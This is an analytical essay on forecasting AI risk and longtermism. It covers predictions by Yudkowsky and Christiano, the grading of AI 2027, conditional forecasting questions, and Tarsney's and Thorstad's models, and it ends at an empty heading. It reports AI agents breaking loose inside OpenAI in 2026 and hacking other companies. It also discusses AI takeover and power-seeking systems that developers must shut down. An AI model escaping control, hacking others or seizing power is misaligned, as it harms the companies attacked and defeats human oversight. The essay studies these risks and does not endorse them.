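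Another reply was that people saw birds fly and guessed that humans would too, long before anyone could build an aircraft. Human brains likewise prove that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if they were the best that physics allows. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to a probability above 80% because it needs much more support.

The most useful contribution lay between the two positions. Someone with a true theory about a later time should be able to predict something about the time before it, though normally not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month, even without knowing the asteroid's colour. People who expected millions of coronavirus infections within five months also had estimates for two months ahead. Anyone who says what the climate will be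 like in 2100 should have a view about 2070, though not about whether it will rain next Tuesday.

This is a fair demand, but it applies less strongly to some theories than to others. The asteroid is visible throughout its approach, but the Gulf Stream might look fairly normal until shortly before it collapsed. One of Barnett's critics argued similarly that a correct theory might not give the date of advanced AI, and that the clearest warning signs might come only after it was too late to act. If so, the lack of a prediction doesn't refute the theory, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe it, because defenders of a false theory could make the same excuse.

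There is also a rule of probability that limits how far anyone can use the excuse. Let *H* be a theory and *E* some possible piece of evidence. Then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H\mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E).$$

Today's confidence is an average of the confidence we would have after seeing *E* and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing *E* would raise our confidence, not seeing it has to lower it. When we already expect *E*, seeing it can raise our confidence only a little, but not seeing it can lower our confidence a lot. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a theory, thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing *E*, and would be 62% sure after seeing it. If *E* fails to appear, their confidence has to fall to 42%, since 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 42 = 60.

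So if people at MIRI became more confident because of what they saw AI systems do, as another participant thought they had, then they could have seen something that would have made them less confident. Yudkowsky's reaction to AlphaGo is a good example. When Google DeepMind's program beat the European Go champion 5–0, he wrote in January 2016 that a sharp jump in ability at Go was a warning sign he had already named in private. By the same rule, each earlier year in which Go programs stayed on trend should have reassured him slightly. (AlphaGo mainly bore on how soon powerful AI might arrive, which is not the same as what it would do.)

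Someone can also become surer of a conclusion by thinking of a new argument, without observing anything. By April 2022, Yudkowsky was writing that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). To the extent that his pessimism came from failed attempts to find a solution, he should have become more hopeful if an attempt had succeeded.

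Yudkowsky's defenders and critics also disagree about whether today's AI systems are evidence about superintelligence. One defender argued that ChatGPT counts against Yudkowsky's expectations only if it is a good guide to how a superintelligence will be designed. A critic answered that future systems will also be neural networks, and will start out understanding human concepts and being motivated by them. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky had once expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had played down the importance of computing power, and had not expected helpful language models to be so easy to make.

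The same disagreement continued in November 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) over how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents support the book's theory only to the extent that they were more likely if it is true than if it is false. People who expect AI systems to misbehave at first and then improve with better training might also have predicted them. To distinguish the two views, supporters of each would need to forecast whether such incidents will become rarer or more serious as AI systems become more capable and developers try to stop them.

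### The search for something to bet on

Yudkowsky had tried to find such forecasts with Paul Christiano in a long 2021 exchange. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly smooth growth, while Yudkowsky expected life to go on more or less as usual until the world abruptly began to end. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, because he thought Yudkowsky's outlook led to bad predictions about everyday events.

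This proved hard to arrange. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs, so they might agree about everything until it was too late. When he said that some dramatic event wouldn't surprise him, he was expressing ignorance, not making a bold prediction. Christiano answered that even so, if Yudkowsky thought dramatic events were more likely than Christiano did, he should be willing to say by how much. The answers to many such questions would gradually show who was right.

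Christiano sketched the arithmetic. Suppose that he gives each of eight events a 4% chance, Yudkowsky gives each a 12% chance, and the events are independent. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.96}{0.88}\right)^8 \approx 2.$$

If exactly one happens, that result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. Either result would change an observer's opinion only modestly, so settling the dispute would take many more questions.

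They did find one clear disagreement. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave less than 4%. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard with a score of 35 out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

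On this question, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by at least four to one. This is a real success for him and a good answer to anyone who thinks his views never lead to testable predictions. But it is a single question about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and the olympiad result doesn't show whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Christiano had also said at the time that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect, so he could lose the bet and keep most of his view.

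Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and says the risk of AI taking over in that year looks more like 10% than 1%. Someone can therefore reject Yudkowsky's account of the path and still think the endpoint he fears is a serious possibility.

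### A scenario with dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach from Yudkowsky and Soares and described one path in as much detail as they could. Their scenario goes month by month, up to a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, though they didn't expect every detail to come true. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for such a breakthrough, but their median dates were somewhat later.

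The great advantage of this method is that people can check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with what had happened by early 2026. A few of the results show how uneven the record was:

| Subject | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
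| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, they had raised the figure to about 75%. Such figures depend a good deal on the choice of measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and averaging all 15 equally in the first assessment gave 75% instead of 65%. The forecasters were also assessing their own predictions, although they published the individual results.

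At 65% of the pace, the rise to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made their dates only slightly earlier.

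The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

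Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They responded by looking for what was wrong with the model, which is how forecasters ought to treat a failed prediction. A theory that commits itself only to the endpoint gives its supporters no such occasion. (The speed-up also fits Christiano's picture from 2021, in which AI gradually gets better at improving AI, more naturally than it fits business as usual until a sharp end.)

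The revisions also show that a few years of data do little to settle the date. Within one year, the same people described progress as slower than the scenario on a set of measures and faster on another measure, and changed their forecasts to match each time. Others who looked at the new evidence drew different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and notes that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift the date dramatically. In Patel's debate, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Erdil gives about 20%.

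Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The grading of *AI 2027* fits this distinction, since the scenario predicted the kinds of things that would happen better than their speed. But neither direction nor speed settles what happens to humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings from roughly the same premises, a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown". Even if every prediction before the endings diverge came true, we would still not know which ending to expect.

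What happens at that point depends largely on what governments and companies decide, and scenarios of this kind have been weakest at predicting those decisions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. His technical forecasts held up, but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is therefore only limited evidence that a scenario's ending is right.

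### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

Many predictions in a scenario would hardly change anyone's mind about extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find predictions that would. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 24 people: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause). The interviewees then named events that would substantially change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, given any earlier events on that branch of the tree.

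The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact conditions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was. A question scores well only if the forecaster expects to learn something from the answer, so a question about a shocking event scores badly if the event almost certainly won't happen.

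The rule about evidence applies here as well. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%, and a particular disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening, would raise that estimate to 11%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the estimate has to fall to 1%. The forecaster learns something either way, but usually not much.

To see whether the interviews had helped, the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. For questions with dates between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

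The scores below are percentages of the maximum possible value:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems disempower people through administration | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI system | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
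| Best of the popular questions (success of a major alignment project) | 0.28% |

The conditions are very specific. The answer to the question about administration, for example, would be yes if by 2030 AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The answer to the one about power-seeking would be yes only if developers tried to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it had done something like acquiring significant resources or manipulating people.

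Even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum, so these forecasters expected most of their uncertainty to remain after learning the answer. The method can identify which events are worth watching, but not whether extinction is likely, because the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what an event would mean.

The two groups also valued different evidence. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning an AI system. The experts were all highly concerned about AI and put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, while the superforecasters were all relatively sceptical. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the difference came from forecasting skill, professional training or existing opinions about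 the risk.

One reason to be careful with the superforecasters' scores is that superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. If superforecasters also underestimated the likelihood of some events in the questions they scored, those scores may be wrong.

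The method is least useful if Yudkowsky is right that there will be little warning. A long wait without a disaster is reassuring only if we would probably have seen one by then had we been on the way to extinction. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected.

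## Whether present actions can change the endpoint

Endpoint-based reasoning seems to be least useful when it is most reliable. If every path leads to the same endpoint, we can predict the far future without knowing the path, but nothing we do will change that endpoint. Our actions might make a lasting difference if the endpoint depends on the path, but then we can't ignore the path when predicting it.

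In a 2020 draft of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney gives an extreme example. He can confidently predict that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars and fewer than $10^{100}$. This is easy to predict for roughly the same reason that it is hard to affect. To make a decision, we need to predict a difference. If *A* and *B* are two possible actions and *E* is an endpoint, we need to know

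$$P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid B).$$

If all paths converge, this is zero, however sure we are of *E*.

Longtermists avoid the dilemma by arguing that several lasting endpoints are possible and that present events affect which one we reach. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper by Greaves and MacAskill, we can influence the outcome in at least two ways, by reducing the risk of premature extinction and by guiding the development of superintelligence.

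The earlier models of a society with two permanent states and a country that opens and closes show why this helps. Suppose, for one century only, people halve the society's 0.01 chance of entering the permanent bad state. Its chance of ending up in the good state rises permanently from 66.7% to 67.0%. Now suppose people instead halve the open country's 0.1 chance of closing, also for one century. The country is 5 percentage points more likely to be open at the end of that century, but only 0.05 points more likely after ten centuries.

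Longtermists still need to know which events could send civilisation into one lasting state instead of another, and which of those states a particular action makes more likely. They can ignore the details of what happens after civilisation enters a lasting state. Someone who wants to stop a pandemic from causing extinction has to understand laboratories, vaccines and quarantines over the next few decades, but doesn't need a history of the next million years. This takes much less knowledge than forecasting the whole path, but it means longtermists can't decide what to do by reasoning from endpoints alone.

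### What a lasting difference requires

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sets three conditions for an effect to matter in the very long run:

- It is path-dependent, so it could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
- It is extremely persistent. We should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, even if that lifetime is long.
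- It has a predictable influence on expected value, so it should change how good we expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

The third condition rules out many lasting effects. Tarsney points out that if you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years, and it wouldn't have been there without you. This meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the object makes nobody's life better or worse.

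Tarsney also points out that for an action to make a lasting difference, the situation that would have existed without it must last too. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to ban a cruel practice, and the ban is permanent. If the country would have banned it 50 years later anyway, the campaign has made a difference for only 50 years. A reformer therefore needs to know both that the reform will survive and that nobody else would have brought it about.

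### Is extinction a special case?

Many people who doubt that we can predictably affect the far future make an exception for preventing extinction, because they think they need only believe that a universe with civilisation is better than an empty one. MacAskill replies that our part of the universe might not stay empty. He roughly guesses that there is a 75% chance that another species or aliens would eventually replace us, so preventing extinction mainly affects *who* lives here.

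Let $V_h$ be the value of a future with human civilisation and $V_r$ the value of one with a replacement, and count an empty future as zero. The gain from preventing extinction is then

$$V_h - 0.75\,V_r.$$

If the replacement would be as good as we are, the gain from preventing our extinction is only a quarter of what it would be if nobody replaced us. If the replacement would be half as good, the gain is 62.5% of that amount. If it would be a third better, there is no gain, and if it would be better still, preventing our extinction would make the far future worse. So people who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future have to judge how good different civilisations would be, which they hoped to avoid.

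In 2021 MacAskill wrote with Greaves and Thornley that the chances of humanity evolving again after extinction were "tiny". This is consistent with his later guess, since another species that built cities would not be humanity. But the value of preventing extinction can depend heavily on whether such a species would evolve, a possibility he had earlier left out.

The problem is more serious for a takeover by AI. If AI systems disempowered or killed everyone, they would probably then build their own civilisation. Someone who thinks we can't tell which civilisations are better therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think an AI civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to judge whether lasting American or lasting Chinese dominance would be better for the world. He is right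 that the two judgements are of the same kind, but one can be much better supported. His comparison could also make a reader less sure about AI takeover instead of more sure about politics.

MacAskill thinks that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, and that most of the reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover, such as who gains power and what institutions they build. For example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we learn by 2100 that the chance of the good future has become either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, which is a third lower.

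If he is right, this century is unusually important. But variance can fall without anyone being able to influence the outcome. Tossing a coin, for example, removes the uncertainty about how it will land, but no one can predictably make it land heads. His estimate is also a personal judgement, based largely on his view that artificial general intelligence will probably arrive within decades and make lock-in possible. The estimate supports his first two conditions much better than his third.

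### How later events cancel an effect

People often object that the effects of our actions will wash out, fading until we should expect the far future to be as it would have been without them. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* models how much this would matter. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, since it saves a life for around $3,000 and he counts each life saved as 30 years. The alternative is research on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. This makes civilisation slightly more likely to exist in 1,000 years, and he asks how much that is worth from then on.

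To estimate how much more likely, he supposes that if everybody worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he assumes it raises the chance by two trillionths of a percentage point, or $2\times10^{-14}$.

Later events can cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new civilisation could appear where the old one would have died out. After the first such event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. If these events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is $e^{-rt}$.

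Suppose first that people never leave the solar system and that having a civilisation is worth a constant amount *v* per year. The total value of making the difference between civilisation and no civilisation is

$$\int_0^\infty v\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{v}{r}.$$

If people settle space at a constant speed, the number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time, so the benefit in year *t* is $kt^3$ for some constant *k*. Each integration by parts lowers the power of *t* by one and brings out a factor of 3/*r*, then 2/*r*, then 1/*r*:

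$$\int_0^\infty k\,t^3 e^{-rt}\,dt = k\cdot\frac{3}{r}\cdot\frac{2}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{r}\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{6k}{r^4}.$$

Halving *r* therefore doubles the value in the first case but multiplies it by $2^4 = 16$ in the second. In both cases the benefit lasts twice as long on average, but a civilisation spreading through space produces most of its value late, when it is largest.

The table gives Tarsney's results for the research as multiples of the value of the health programme:

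| Average time between cancelling events | People stay in the solar system | People settle space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

(The last step in the right-hand column is less than 10,000-fold because settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would run out of Milky Way after about 1.3 million years, and stars are much rarer beyond it.)

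If people settle space, the research is worth more than the health programme when *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If they stay in the solar system, *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks *r* is plausibly, but not obviously, below the first threshold, and finds the second extremely demanding. He suggests that the evolution of another intelligent species might by itself push *r* above the second threshold, but this seems too strong. At a constant rate of 0.000000012 per year, a new species would be 99.8% likely to appear within the 500 million years that his model allows for life on Earth, while MacAskill guesses only that one is more likely than not.

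Tarsney chose most of his figures to be unfavorable to longtermism. If $1 million raised the probability of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as the Earth does now, the research would have the higher expected value even without space settlement, as long as *r* was below 0.006 per year.

Differences in *r* also help explain a disagreement about priorities. Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform or make it without our help. He therefore thinks preventing extinction may be the better priority. But if AI lets institutions last for millions of years, as MacAskill thinks it might, *r* could be very low for some reforms too.

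### Tiny chances of enormous value

Nobody knows what *r* is, so Tarsney considers giving small probabilities to favourable cases. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or lower. The table gives a value of 47 million for that case. Multiplying this by the combined probability of one in a million leaves 47, so the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme.

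The figure grows quickly if we add more exotic possibilities, such as settlers travelling at 80% of the speed of light and surrounding stars with computers that run enormous numbers of happy simulated minds. Tarsney gives these low probabilities as well. The case in which all his favourable assumptions hold has a probability of one in 100 trillion, yet it makes the research at least 160 billion times as valuable as the health programme.

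He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust if we simply maximise expected value. But it may depend on assumptions whose joint probability is $10^{-18}$ or less, although with more optimistic but still reasonable figures that probability might be more like one in 100 million. Many people think expected value is a bad guide when tiny probabilities of vast stakes decide the answer. Philosophers call a willingness to follow it anyway "fanaticism".

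This is a problem even for someone willing to gamble, because when the least likely cases dominate the average, the decision depends on the probabilities for which we have the least evidence. One anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of the fast-travelling, star-powered future might be as low as $10^{-1000}$. Tarsney reasonably calls this overconfident, but admits that the evidence does not indisputably support his own view. A probability of $10^{-1000}$ would make that future irrelevant to the decision, and no observation could settle who is right.

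### Why most effects may shrink

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that long-run effects may be the most important consideration in a few decisions, but expects them to be small in most, partly because large, lasting effects seem to be rare. He cites studies of the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam that found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies claim to have found lasting effects, such as reduced trust in the parts of Africa the slave trade hit hardest, but Thorstad notes that many of these findings are disputed.

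This is good evidence about ordinary policies but weaker evidence about extinction, which leaves no survivors to rebuild. A bombed city still has its harbour and its roads to other cities, and survivors and newcomers can rebuild it. In this way it resembles the country that opens and closes.

Thorstad infers that the probability of a long-run effect usually falls quickly as the effect gets larger. Whether we can ignore the largest effects depends on how quickly it falls. If effects ten times as large are always 100 times less likely, each step up in size adds only a tenth as much to the expected total as the step before, so we can ignore the largest effects. But if they are only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much, and the largest effects dominate. Thorstad's example of a rapid fall is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten lives, where the chance of an effect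 larger than 50 lives is less than one in a million. The studies of bombed cities can't show whether the chances of astronomically large effects fall this fast.

His next reason is that possible good and bad effects may largely cancel. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or might kill the founder's chief opponent. Even now, he thinks, it is very hard to say whether the Roman sacking of Carthage did more good or harm in the long run. When we know little about an action's long-run value, Thorstad thinks we should start by treating good and bad effects as about equally likely. As in Rethink Priorities' estimates, a noisier forecast should then move us less. In one formal version, we should keep only a fraction

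$$D = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}$$

of what a forecast tells us. Here $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is that of the forecast's errors. If the errors are typically three times as large as the true values, *D* is one tenth, and a forecast that an action will save 1,000 lives should lead us to expect 100.

This reduces the forecast benefit but does not reverse it. A tenth of an astronomical benefit is still astronomical, so the argument succeeds against longtermism only if the errors are also enormous or the forecast benefit was modest.

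Thorstad adds that we can choose only among the options we have thought of. Perhaps there are seventeen children somewhere whose lives would transform history if doctors saved their sight on certain days, but no donor could find them. Tarsney makes a similar point with an imaginary book that contains instructions for key people, along with scientific discoveries impressive enough to make them listen. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence could write it and put civilisation on a good course. Any of us could physically type the book, but we don't know what to type.

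The clearest exception for Thorstad is the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers can predict asteroid orbits well, and extinction would last. Even so, the case is closer than he suggests. He assumes that one such asteroid hits the Earth every 6,000 centuries and that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With his lowest estimate of $10^{13}$ future lives, a century of complete protection would save

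$$10^{13}\times\frac{1}{6000}\times 10^{-6}\approx 1{,}700$$

lives in expectation, at about $42,000 each. (Thorstad gives a figure of $7, which seems to leave out the chance of an impact.) Since health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars, the survey beats them only if we expect something like $10^{14}$ future lives or more.

Greaves and colleagues use that number, but they put the risk of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, while Thorstad's assumptions imply one in six billion. These estimates differ by a factor of 6,000, even though scientists understand this danger unusually well.

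Even if the survey and a few similar projects pass the test, that would not make the far future decisive in most choices. Greaves and Tarsney likewise think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

Thorstad also mentions the worry that detecting asteroids will encourage people to develop dangerous ways of deflecting them. If people can push an asteroid away from the Earth, they may be able to push one towards it. We can weigh this risk only because somebody thought of it, and depending on its size, the survey could have made extinction more likely.

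DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this problem affects everything we might do for the far future. Uncertainty means not knowing which of the possibilities on a list is true, whereas unawareness means that some possibilities aren't on the list or that we understand them too vaguely to assess them. DiGiovanni thinks we can't trust our intuitive comparisons between actions to account properly for factors we are unaware of. We would then be clueless, meaning unable to say whether an action is good or bad overall.

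Suppose the effects we know about are worth +10. If we think the unknown effects are equally likely to be good or bad, with an average of zero, the total is still +10 and we should act. But suppose the most we can say is that their expected value lies somewhere between −100 and +100. The total then lies between −90 and +110, and we don't know whether it is positive. Learning about another benefit worth +5 moves the range to −85 to +115, which still includes both negative and positive totals.

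Unawareness is a more radical objection than Thorstad's argument about cancellation. If long-run effects roughly cancel, we can ignore them and fund the health programme for its immediate benefits. But if we can't say what they add up to, an impartial person who cares about *all* the consequences has no basis for preferring the health programme either. Unawareness is therefore an odd objection for someone who wants to replace longtermism with a concern for the near future, because that person also needs a reason to set the distant effects aside.

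Greaves and MacAskill consider a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future and might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of the benefits of science. They accept that we may be in a similar position, but they treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty. Everyone makes decisions with simplified models, and we can put all the unlisted possibilities into a single "something else" category with its own probability and value. But we still have to decide what that value is. A shopkeeper can use losses from many ordinary years to budget for unexpected ones, but nobody has a record of actions and all their consequences over millions of years.

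DiGiovanni's argument requires us to expect that, if we were idealised agents who could add up all the consequences, we would judge one action better than the other. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that we may be able to reach that verdict indirectly, without listing the consequences ourselves. This is right in principle, since a patient can have good reason to expect a drug to work without knowing what it does in the body. But the patient can rely on trials in which the drug helped other people, and for the far future we would need some comparable sign that a type of action tends to turn out well. Peace and honest inquiry are plausible candidates because they have helped people with many different aims, but it is a much larger claim that they also improve the next billion years.

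DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on refusing to narrow the range of −100 to +100. Narrowing the range and insisting that it must include zero are both judgements made with little evidence. The argument is strongest where we can point to specific considerations that would reverse our verdict, as we can with asteroid deflection, and weaker where it relies only on the possibility that some unspecified consideration would reverse it.

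### Does "extinct or not" escape the problem?

A coarse endpoint might seem to avoid unawareness. Humanity will either be extinct at a given date or it won't, so there is no third possibility for us to overlook. Suppose an action changes the probability of survival by $\Delta p$. If we ignore its other effects, the change in the far future's expected value is

$$\Delta p \times (V_{\text{survival}} - V_{\text{extinction}}).$$

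The two categories cover everything, but we still have to know the sign of each factor. The asteroid example shows how an unforeseen effect could reverse the sign of $\Delta p$. This risk seems small for some actions. For example, a well-stocked, sealed refuge would probably make survival more likely in many kinds of disaster, including some nobody has imagined.

The sign of the second factor is harder to know, because "survival" includes futures that we haven't thought of. Suppose we believe that 60% of futures in which humanity survives are good, with a value of +1, and 40% are bad, with a value of −1. The average is +0.2. Now suppose we discover another kind of future, worth −3, and give it a probability of 10%. The average becomes

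$$0.9\times 0.2 + 0.1\times(-3) = -0.12,$$

and survival looks worse than an empty universe. A newly discovered kind of *good* future could just as easily push the average up. The value of extinction can change too, since it depends on who would replace us.

Tarsney raises the related worry that a civilisation might last but keep moving between good and bad conditions. He doubts that the good and bad would balance almost exactly, and that seems right. However, knowing that the average value is clearly different from zero doesn't help if we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

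So a coarse endpoint makes it easier to predict whether an action will have a lasting effect, but not whether that effect will be good. People who want to prevent extinction also have a near-term reason that avoids this difficulty, which is that extinction within our lifetimes would kill everyone alive.

We could instead choose an endpoint that is bad by definition, such as a permanent dictatorship whose rulers torture their enemies for entertainment. We don't need to know much else about the far future to want to avoid that. MacAskill thinks the danger is real, because the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths. But knowing that an endpoint is bad doesn't tell us how to prevent it. Widespread surveillance might stop one group from seizing power with a biological weapon, but it might equally help the government that installed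 it stay in power forever.

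## Aiming at a final state or at a good intermediate one

People who can influence which endpoint civilisation reaches still have to decide what to aim for. One approach is to work out which endpoint is best and plan backwards from it.

Popper's 1947 address *Utopia and Violence* sets out the case for aiming at a final state before attacking it. The case starts from the claim that an action is rational only if it serves some end. On this argument, we must settle our ultimate political ends before acting, since otherwise we can't tell whether our intermediate aims lead towards them. We then need a blueprint of the ideal society and a plan of the historical path to it. Popper called this view Utopianism and thought it "all too attractive".

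A final aim is most useful when many problems arise at once. A government that can afford only one of two good projects can ask which brings its ideal society closer. It can also avoid cheap decisions that would cause trouble later. For example, a city that wants an underground railway in fifty years can keep the route clear of deep foundations now.

### Working backwards in energy planning

Energy planners have a method of this kind called backcasting, in which they choose a goal and then work out how to reach it. John Robinson coined the term in *Energy backcasting* (1982), drawing on the physicist Amory Lovins's work on energy policy in the 1970s. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for periods of 20 to 100 years. Mander et al. (2008) contrast it with "prospective" scenarios, which extend present influences forward, and argue that climate change calls for a break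 with long-term trends.

An analysis of West Germany in RMI's *Energy Economics and Climate* gives an example of such a goal. (RMI is an energy research institute that Lovins co-founded.) The analysis kept economic output at its 1973 level and assumed no change in how people lived, except that they would be more comfortable. It found that efficiency improvements using only technology that already existed could cut the energy needed by 82%. Improving all the buildings, vehicles and factories would take decades.

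Suppose that planners adopted this goal and allowed 40 years. Energy use would have to fall each year by

$$1-0.18^{1/40}\approx 4.2\%.$$

If output grew by 2% a year and the planners wanted to cut total energy use by 82% over 40 years, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall by 6.1% a year. They could then work out what tasks this would require. If the country had 20 million homes to insulate, builders would have to finish 500,000 a year. If builders could manage only 200,000, the work would take a century, and the planners would need more builders or a later date.

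Backcasting can reveal possibilities that extending a trend would miss. Most American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 were too high, partly because forecasters didn't foresee how much efficiency would improve after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. But a backcast shows only that people could reach a goal, not that they will. It works best when the goal is uncontroversial and planners can correct their mistakes along the way. Nearly everyone would like a warm house that uses less fuel, but people agree much less about the ideal civilisation.

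### Popper's case against blueprints

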